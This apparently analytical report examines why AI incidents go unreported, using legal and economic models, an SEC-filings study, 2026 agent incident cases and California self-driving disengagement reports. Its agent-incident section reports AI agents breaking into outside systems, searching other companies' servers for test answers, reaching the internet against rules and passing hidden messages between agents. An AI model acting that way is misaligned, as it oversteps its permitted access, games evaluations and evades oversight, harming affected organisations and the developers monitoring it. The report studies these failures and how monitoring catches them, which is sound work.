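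McGregor attributes companies' absence mainly to tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. A plaintiff has to establish a harm, and a company that catalogues its AI incidents is creating a list of harms that plaintiffs could use. He thinks the legal risk to companies is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. The chatbot company Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

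Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues" instead of incident reports. These include user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in a model, and they can serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. A plaintiff could still ask for them in discovery, but a bug report that doesn't mention an injured person is less damaging to the company and harder for a researcher to count as an incident.

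McGregor's explanation for governments is political. Governments have long coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this helps both companies and the public. A collection of AI harms looks more like product safety data, which can increase the liability of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission fought hard for its authority to collect and publish such data, and opponents still contest that authority. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress shortly before McGregor's essay, would define competing terms and create a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary reporting.

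He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and expand later. This seems politically realistic. The first stage would cover an attack that hijacks an AI agent, but it would leave out many of the harms that the public databases record, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match.

He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He is working with Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

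### What happens when lawyers control the records

US companies already handle many cyberattacks in a similar way. They often have a law firm hire and direct the technical investigators, hoping that two legal rules will let them withhold the findings. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents prepared for an expected lawsuit.

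*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines the effects of legal privilege on cybersecurity through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

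The lawyers also worried about recommendations for improving security. One explained that if investigators listed nine fixes and the client made only three, the list could be used as evidence after the next attack. Several lawyers were less likely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor. Another said he asked for a full report only when the attack had affected nobody. The incidents most worth learning from may therefore have the least detailed written records.

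Putting a law firm in charge of an investigation doesn't guarantee that the findings stay secret. In 2019, a breach at the bank Capital One exposed the data of 100 million customers. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, whose report explained which defences had failed and what to change. A federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with technical staff and managers, and had a contract with Mandiant before the breach.

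Schwarcz and colleagues found that this ruling made many lawyers more restrictive. Courts have since "increasingly chipped away" at the protection of investigators' reports, according to Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026). Sharing a privileged report with an outsider, such as an insurer, can also forfeit the privilege. Sending it to an incident database would presumably have the same effect.

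McGregor's advice is difficult to follow because the documents that help engineers most are the hardest to keep legally privileged. A legal guide on JD Supra warns that reports full of technical findings and recommended fixes look like business documents. In a 2021 case described in Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, a court refused to protect a breach report because its real purpose was to provide cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice.

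A company could reduce this risk by giving its lawyers the full account of an incident and telling its engineers only what to change. For example, the lawyers might learn how an AI agent came to delete a customer's files, while the engineers hear only that the agent must ask before deleting anything. The engineers could then prevent an exact repeat, but they might miss a related fault because they don't know the cause, and other companies would learn nothing from the incident.

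The evidence from cybersecurity may not fully apply to AI. Interviews can't establish how common a practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' general counsels, whose departments would carry out McGregor's plan. An AI developer also has more use for detailed records than a hacked bank does, since the failure is in its own product. Still, Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI companies will avoid the pattern in cyber insurance, where companies suppress investigators' findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence. McGregor's plan might preserve some learning inside a company, but it gives the company no new reason to report incidents to outsiders.

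### Why silence doesn't give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and a separate paper by Paul Milgrom that year showed that, in some markets, buyers' suspicion of sellers who keep quiet can force every seller to disclose.

Suppose that five AI companies had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents last year. Customers know that each company has an exact count, but they don't know the counts. A company loses $1 million in sales for each incident that customers believe it had. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each had two incidents, the average.

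The companies with no incidents and one incident both do better by publishing their counts. Customers then assume that the remaining three companies averaged three incidents, so the company with two publishes as well. That raises the average for the last two to 3.5, so the company with three also benefits from publishing. Only the company with four is left, and customers can infer its count even if it doesn't publish.

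Economists call this process unravelling. It happens only if companies can't lie, publishing costs nothing, and outsiders know the company has something to publish. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* attributes the first condition to antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

If publishing is costly, the process stops early. Suppose each company in the example must pay $1.2 million for an audit before it can publish its count. The companies with zero and one incident still publish. The company with two would lose $3.2 million by publishing but only $3 million by staying silent with the other two, so three of the five companies don't publish. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this result to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, who published it in the early 1980s.

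For AI incidents, the bigger problem is probably that outsiders don't know whether a company has found anything. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this situation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that someone with evidence can pretend to have none, and someone who has none can't prove it.

Suppose 100 companies use similar AI systems and ten of them have found a serious incident. A company known to have had one would lose $10 million in sales. If all ten stay silent, customers can only assume that each of the 100 has a 10% chance of hiding an incident, which costs each company about $1 million. Any of the ten that reported its incident would lose $10 million instead. The other 90 can't expose them by declaring themselves free of incidents, because customers can't check that a company looked carefully and found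 nothing.

A company that stays silent about an incident can look like one that found nothing, but this is harder if outsiders know it has found something. In Dye's model, from *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received any information. A rumour that a company is investigating a failure could therefore make silence more damaging to the company, even if outsiders don't know what failed.

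Penalties for hiding bad news help only up to a point. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled a firm that faces a costly lawsuit if its bad news comes out before the firm discloses it. Investors who expect the firm to disclose bad news treat silence as good news and raise the share price. The higher price makes silence more attractive to a firm with bad news, so firms in the model disclose it only some of the time.

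Marinovic and Varas also considered whistle-blowers who have to spend money to investigate and earn a reward if they find something. Some concealment then remains however large the penalty, because if no firm hid anything, nobody would pay to investigate, and hiding would become safe.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows theoretically that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure, as well as its size, can lead companies to disclose bad news systematically.

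### When reporting is the cheaper choice

A simple model can show how much the different motives matter. In it, a company has found an incident that no law requires it to report, and the incident has a probability *p* of becoming public anyway, perhaps through an employee, a customer or a journalist. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of preparing and filing a report | 0.1 |
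| R | Loss if the company reports (lawsuits, lost customers) | 10 |
| b | Benefit of candour, such as greater trust | 0.2 |
| L | Loss if others reveal the incident | 10 |
| K | Extra penalty for having hidden it | 5 |

Reporting costs the company c + R − b, or $9.9 million. Hiding costs L + K, or $15 million, but only if the incident comes out, so the expected cost is p × 15. Reporting is the cheaper choice if:

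p > (c + R − b) ÷ (L + K)

If a company would lose $9.9 million by reporting an incident and $15 million if it hid the incident and was exposed, the break-even chance of exposure is 9.9 ÷ 15, or 66%. A company that puts the chance at 30% would expect to lose $4.5 million by hiding the incident, which is less than the $9.9 million it would lose by reporting it, so it would stay silent.

| Change to the original values | Calculation | Break-even chance |
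|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 ÷ 15 | 66% |
| Filing is free (c = 0) | 9.8 ÷ 15 | 65% |
| No penalty for hiding (K = 0) | 9.9 ÷ 10 | 99% |
| A liability shield cuts the loss from reporting (R = 2) | 1.9 ÷ 15 | 13% |
| A larger penalty for hiding (K = 40) | 9.9 ÷ 50 | 20% |
| A much worse incident (R and L = 100) | 99.9 ÷ 105 | 95% |

The company with a 30% chance of exposure would report if it had the shield or faced the larger penalty. A simpler reporting form would make almost no difference. Trout and colleagues want the government to streamline voluntary, anonymised reporting to an incident database. In this model, the anonymity would matter far more than the streamlining because it could reduce R.

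The last row shows why a fixed penalty works badly for serious incidents. An extra $5 million penalty strongly deters a company from hiding an incident that would cost it $1 million, but hardly matters when the incident would cost $100 million. Penalties for hiding can be much larger than $5 million. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it handled reports of cars accelerating unintentionally.

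Evidence from cyberattacks supports the prediction that companies hide the worst cases. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks from 2010 to 2015 that public companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack and 3.56% in the month after outsiders discovered a hidden one, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018).

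Some of that difference could come from investors punishing the concealment, which would be part of K. But the hidden attacks were also more severe by two other measures, the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen. The data can't include hidden attacks that nobody discovered.

The researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack once there is a 40% chance that investors already believe it has happened. The break-even chance above follows similar logic but concerns future exposure.

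They also think fear of lawsuits is probably the real reason for most non-disclosure. Yet technology companies, which they treated as facing a high risk of litigation, were more likely to disclose. The model allows for both effects because lawsuits can raise both the cost of reporting (R) and the cost of getting caught (L and K). Stricter liability makes companies more candid if it raises the cost of getting caught more than the cost of reporting.

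### Incidents the company never finds

The model covers only incidents that the company already knows about. If a company detects 40% of its incidents and reports all of them, 60% are still missing from the database. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies criminologists' term for unrecorded crime, the "dark figure", to misbehaviour by AI systems, and notes that monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic has covered only part of their systems' activity.

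Companies also choose how hard to look, and penalties can affect that choice. A company that has never found an incident isn't hiding it, so if the incident comes out, it loses L but doesn't pay K. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected costs in $ millions are:

| | Company never finds the incident | Company finds it and takes the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5.0 | 7.5 (hides it) |
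| Shield (R = 2) | 5.0 | 1.9 (reports it) |
| Larger penalty (K = 40) | 5.0 | 9.9 (reports it) |

With the larger penalty, the company reports what it finds but would have been better off not finding it, whereas with the shield it gains by looking. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The figures overstate the benefit of not looking, because they leave out the value of fixing a fault before it causes more harm. A court might also penalise a company for failing to look.

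The model also omits other factors that could change the answer in either direction. The company may badly misjudge the chance of exposure, especially if several employees know about the incident. It can also wait to report until a leak looks likely. The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the engineer who finds the incident, the manager responsible for the product and the lawyer may each have something different to lose.

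### What companies tell their investors

Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offer a partial test of when companies disclose AI risks, because misleading statements in them can make a company liable. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents from their merged collection with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one.

The researchers used language models, whose labels agreed closely with a human's, to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. They then checked whether the company had warned about the relevant type of risk before each incident, and whether its next regular filing warned about that type or another filing reported the incident itself. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. Filings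 by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered that type of risk, but not the type involved in another incident that month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
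| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

A company in the last group, labeled "missed", did not necessarily hide the incident or break the law, because the risk may not have mattered to investors. A risk could also count as disclosed if the company published a general warning that didn't mention the incident.

The share of incidents missing from the filings depended heavily on who bore the harm, from 33% for system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, to 98% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Someone whose privacy is violated may be able to sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any individual a claim. Similarly, filings missed 42% of incidents involving fraud and manipulation. In most of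 these, somebody else had misused the company's system, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

This need not conflict with McGregor's view that liability keeps companies quiet, because the two concern different kinds of disclosure. A company that gives a general warning that AI may make mistakes admits nothing, and the warning can protect it from a claim that it misled investors. In the model, such a warning has an R close to zero and a substantial K. R is much higher for a detailed account of one incident.

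The share missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more candid, or they may have added broader warnings after ChatGPT made AI risks prominent. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of their actual exposure. Even when a filing had already covered the type of risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

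The overall 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The share missed was 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and still 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted. The incidents came from the public databases, so the study shares their bias towards events that journalists noticed. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents. The study also leaves out companies that were private at the time, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

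## How did the AI agent incidents of 2026 become known?

Between May and August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using computers) repeatedly broke into or misused other organisations' systems while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were training or testing the agents. Most of the affected organisations seem not to have noticed at the time. The developers could therefore often choose whether to tell anyone, so these incidents are a rough test of voluntary disclosure.

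| Incident | Happened | Developer learned of it | Developer told those affected | Became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20–21 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
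| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | No published date | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| An Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | 1 in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | US officials |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic |

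### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to AI agents, but the company said it didn't know whose model they ran on. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking a test of hacking skills and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI didn't know this when Hugging Face announced the breach. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

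Two days later, a security alert about OpenAI's internal research systems led staff to stop the test and investigate. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in at its own systems, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

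Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, while OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own agents. Few victims could have done what Hugging Face did. It used AI to spot the attack and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial AI models would not process the attack data, so its staff ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers. They could describe the attacker's behaviour but couldn't identify its developer.

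OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team fixed some of the weaknesses and let testing resume. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

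At that stage, OpenAI knew of no harm outside the company, so the public databases would probably have had no incident to record, though a system that collected near misses might have had several.

OpenAI's announcement didn't identify everyone affected. In a longer account published on 27 July, Hugging Face mentioned that the agents had also entered a testing environment hosted by another provider. The next day, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the environment belonged to a Modal customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's technical report in August covered this case and another, in which the agents had used somebody's account on a service that the report calls only "Organization 1".

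### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

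In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline, in Australian time:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs.
- At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
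- On the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a security weakness.
- About nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate national cybersecurity.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 24 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

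In its email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified, said that the model had read internal files, and offered a briefing. But a helpful outsider might report an ordinary software flaw in much the same way, and to the same address. The email resembles the "incident analogues" that McGregor says companies collect in place of incident reports. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have been faster.

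The government was also slow. Albanese made his announcement two weeks after OpenAI's email, and the released messages show that staff worried OpenAI would go public before the government was ready.

### Gemini and the outside tester

In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. The exercise involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally given Gemini internet access. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

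Irregular says it told all the relevant developers about the problem in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* made Gemini's part public in September and that Google confirmed the story. Google said it had contacted the affected companies, but the article gives no date. If Google waited until September, the companies spent weeks not knowing that an AI model had been inside their systems, whereas a warning in July would have let them protect themselves and left only the public uninformed.

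TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google kept the breaches quiet "for months". From what Irregular has said, Google may not have known about them for roughly the first half of that time. It was then silent for seven or eight weeks.

Other developers had already gone public by then. The same problems at Irregular had led to similar incidents with other developers' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own over the summer. Kolt and colleagues list the fear of being the only one to report among the main obstacles to disclosure. That fear should have been much weaker for Google by August, but the company waited another six weeks to go public.

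### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic's best-known incidents involved public web forms. One of its models submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites other outlets in reporting that the tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources.

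Anthropic found these incidents in late September. It told the State Department on Thursday 8 October, and the story was public by the end of Friday. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official for the details of the visa applications. Philadelphia police issued their own statement. Anthropic published a report late on Friday that confirmed several incidents, including the false tip, but didn't go into detail about the other government agencies involved.

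The White House's AI task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". It didn't specify a penalty for companies that fail to do so.

### Late detection and late disclosure

A company can't disclose an incident before it knows about it, so not all of these cases are late disclosure, though people often describe them that way. The table splits the delay into the time until the developer learned of the incident and the time from then until the public learned of it. Where the sources say only "late July" or "late September", the ranges assume a date on or after the 21st.

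| Incident | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Gemini | 51–91 days | 49–59 days |
| First visa application | 113–152 days | 9–18 days |
| Police tip | 65–74 days | 9–18 days |

The police tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic didn't know about it for at least 65 of those days. A heavy penalty for hiding incidents would not have directly shortened that time. The break-even model in the previous section also covers only incidents that a company has already found.

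The Medicare breach is a clearer case of late disclosure. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, and another 14 days passed before the public heard. OpenAI may have needed some of the 29 days to work out what its agent had done and whose system it had entered. But Services Australia couldn't start fixing the portal until it knew about the breach, and its staff took only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness after seeing the email.

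Late detection depends partly on how much a company chooses to monitor. Anthropic's reviewers eventually found the visa applications and the police tip by reading test transcripts, so the evidence had existed all along. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

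The companies' new practices mostly address this part of the problem. OpenAI wrote in August that the breach "should never have occurred". It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

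Anthropic switched off some of its models' live web access during tests and added more oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Irregular changed its testing process too.

These measures should prevent some incidents and reveal others sooner. They would do less to shorten a delay like the 29 days in the Medicare case, because OpenAI's August post sets no deadline for notifying organisations its agents have affected.

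### Did one disclosure lead to others?

The Hugging Face breach clearly led OpenAI to search its own records. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that OpenAI found more cases of agents leaving their test environments during the review it announced after the breach. OpenAI probably found the Medicare breach through the same effort, since it had recorded that breach by 12 August after a retrospective review. If Hugging Face hadn't caught the intruders in July, Services Australia might never have received its email.

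Reuters heard about the extra cases from unnamed sources, and CTech's account relies on Reuters, so OpenAI didn't control how the news of its review came out.

Two outside testers also announced cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had documented 19 actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI published its own summary of the outside testers' cases and said it would review its approach to such testing. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face news prompted the testers to check their records, although they may have been checking already.

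A first search can miss incidents. Anthropic had reported breaches of its own by about the end of July. The first visa application and the police tip were already in its records by then, but it didn't find them until late September.

These searches also make incident counts harder to interpret. The five incidents in the table all happened between May and August, but four became public in September or October. Counting them by announcement date would make agents seem to get much worse in the autumn, although part of the apparent change came from companies starting to look for incidents.

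### How well did voluntary disclosure work?

The strongest evidence that developers disclose incidents voluntarily is that they reported some to organisations that hadn't noticed them. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, and the State Department learned from Anthropic that a model had written 20 of its visa applications. Either company could have tried to keep its incident secret. But after July both were under scrutiny, and employees who knew about the incidents could have revealed them.

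OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence, even though it came within a day of OpenAI discovering that role. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and had an OpenAI server's address in its evidence, so OpenAI was unlikely to keep its role secret. A company acting only in its own interest would probably have disclosed it too.

OpenAI's follow-up was more impressive. On 26 August, five weeks after its announcement, it published a detailed technical report that included the warnings its staff had missed. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

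In the cyberattack investigations that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing anything like a full account. OpenAI released one even though the security company CrowdStrike was similarly working for its outside lawyers. But the account came from OpenAI itself, and any separate findings that CrowdStrike gave the lawyers could remain privileged. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

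The public rarely heard about these incidents first from the developer, which is evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach, a prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach, and a newspaper revealed Gemini's break-ins. Hugging Face and Modal disclosed the Modal customer's case. In another case, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. Among the five incidents in the table, the clearest example of a developer speaking first is OpenAI's admission that the agents in the Hugging Face breach were its own.

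Telling the victim is sometimes more urgent than telling the public. Telling Services Australia on 12 August and the public a month later would have been better than telling both on 10 September, because the agency could have fixed the portal in the meantime. A developer may also have good reason to withhold details until the victim has fixed the vulnerability. That could justify some of the delay in the Medicare case, but it is a weaker justification for Google's silence, because Irregular said in September that it had resolved all known problems on its side weeks earlier.

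### The incidents that stayed hidden

These cases can't show how often companies stay silent, because the table includes only incidents that became public. Suppose developers found 50 similar incidents in 2026 and disclosed five. The table could look the same as if they had found five and disclosed them all.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than average for the same reason. The first visa application took between 131 and 161 days to become public. An August incident that took as long would not yet have been public in early December. The table therefore includes summer incidents that became public quickly but misses slower ones.

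The sample is also unusual because all five incidents involve three of the world's most closely watched AI companies, and all happened during training or testing, when the developer or its tester could keep a full record of what the model did. A small company whose customer-service agent misuses another firm's website may keep no such record and would have no outside tester to notice. Even these five incidents could easily have stayed unknown. The State Department had 20 false visa applications and the Philadelphia police had a false tip, but neither seems to have realised that an AI model had sent them until after Anthropic read its own transcripts.

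## What did California's disengagement reports leave out?

The developers in the 2026 agent incidents could often choose whether to tell anyone, but from 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how often their technology failed or a driver had to take over. These reports show what happens when a company has to report but can largely decide what counts.

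California defines a disengagement as the switching off of a self-driving system during operation because it failed or because safety required a person to take over. For each one, the company reported the date, the type of road, who switched the system off and a short description of the cause. It also reported how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode. In the year to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026 because it concluded that they revealed little about safety.

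### "Failure" and "safe operation"

California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, gives the full definition of a disengagement. Switching off autonomous mode counted if it followed a detected "failure" of the self-driving technology, or if "safe operation" meant that the test driver had to take over at once. For a car with no driver, it counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required switching it off.

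Suppose a test car approaches a double-parked lorry, and the driver takes the wheel because they aren't sure the car will steer around it. The software has reported no error, so nobody has detected a failure. Nobody knows whether safe operation required the takeover, because nobody knows what the car would have done without it. One company might report the event while another leaves it out, and both could defend their decisions.

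"Failure" is open to interpretation too. If the software hands control back to the driver at a construction zone it wasn't designed to handle, a company could call that a failure or say the software worked as intended.

The DMV set no common standard for reporting disengagements. Each company decided what counted as a disengagement and which ones to report, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019).

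### What Google, Apple and Cruise counted

Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, didn't report every time a driver took the wheel, which it admitted happened many thousands of times a year. According to Harris in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the company ran a simulation after a takeover to see what the car would have done on its own, and reported the takeover only if the car would have done something unsafe.

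For 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. It calculated that in nine of them the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing, compared with 13 in Google's 2015 report. If "many thousands" of takeovers means at least 3,000, Waymo reported no more than about 4% of them.

The simulation is a reasonable way to apply the definition, since it is meant to test whether safety required the driver to act. A report of nine likely collisions is also more useful than a report of thousands of unexplained takeovers. But Waymo built the simulator and chose how the simulated pedestrians and drivers would react. If the simulator made the car look safer than it was, Waymo would report fewer disengagements, and outsiders couldn't check because they never saw the takeovers Waymo discarded.

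Apple changed its counting method in the middle of its first report. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* gives the figures for both methods:

| | April 2017 to June 2018 | July to November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What Apple counted | All takeovers by drivers and all handovers by the software | "Important" disengagements only |
| Miles in autonomous mode | 24,604 | 56,135 |
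| Disengagements | 76,557 | 28 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 3,112 | 0.5 |

Apple's reported disengagement rate fell by a factor of about 6,200 in 2018 when the company changed which disengagements it counted. Apple had told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. The first method counted all these takeovers, while the second counted only events that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. The cars may also have improved that year, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

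Apple told the DMV about the change in a December 2018 letter, calling its earlier reporting "over-inclusive" and saying that it expected to concentrate on important disengagements in future. The missing takeovers are therefore a documented omission, which Apple could justify by the wording of the rule.

In November 2017, a Twitter user reported that a car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, had run a red light in San Francisco. Cruise told Jalopnik, for *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, that the light had changed while the car was crossing the crosswalk, and that the test driver had then taken control to avoid blocking it. Cruise's report listed four disengagements for that month but left out this takeover. The company said this was because there had been no system failure and no immediate safety need.

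Cruise confirmed the takeover, so the report certainly left it out. It is less clear whether the rule required Cruise to include it. A car stopped on a crosswalk can force pedestrians into traffic, but it isn't obvious that this made the takeover necessary for "safe operation".

A more serious allegation suggests that Cruise underreported its disengagements the previous year. Cruise reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles of driving in San Francisco in November 2016, and declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. A person involved in the tests told the news site The Information that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, over several dozen miles. If "several dozen" means 50, then 2,300 miles would have produced about 180 to 230 disengagements, at least 30 times as many as Cruise reported. This estimate doesn't prove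 underreporting, because it relies on one unnamed person's recollection and assumes that the other cars performed similarly.

Other companies made similar choices in their reports. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) reviewed the California data as possible evidence of autonomous systems' safety and found that some manufacturers omitted takeovers they considered unnecessary. There seems to be no audited count of any company's takeovers, so nobody can calculate what share the reports left out. An audit would have been feasible because a test car can log every switch between autonomous and manual control. Inspectors could have drawn a random sample from those logs and classified the takeovers without knowing which ones the company had reported.

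### Two identical fleets with different rates

A counting rule can change a fleet's reported disengagement rate by a factor of ten. Suppose two companies run identical cars on the same roads with equally cautious drivers. Each fleet covers 100,000 miles and has 200 takeovers, for the same reasons. Company A reports every takeover, while company B reports only failures and takeovers that simulation shows were necessary.

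| Reason for the takeover | Number in each fleet | Company A reports | Company B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over at the end of a route | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| The driver is cautious, but the simulation finds no danger | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The simulation finds that the car would have done something unsafe | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The software or hardware fails | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** | **20** |
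| **Per 1,000 miles** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **0.2** |

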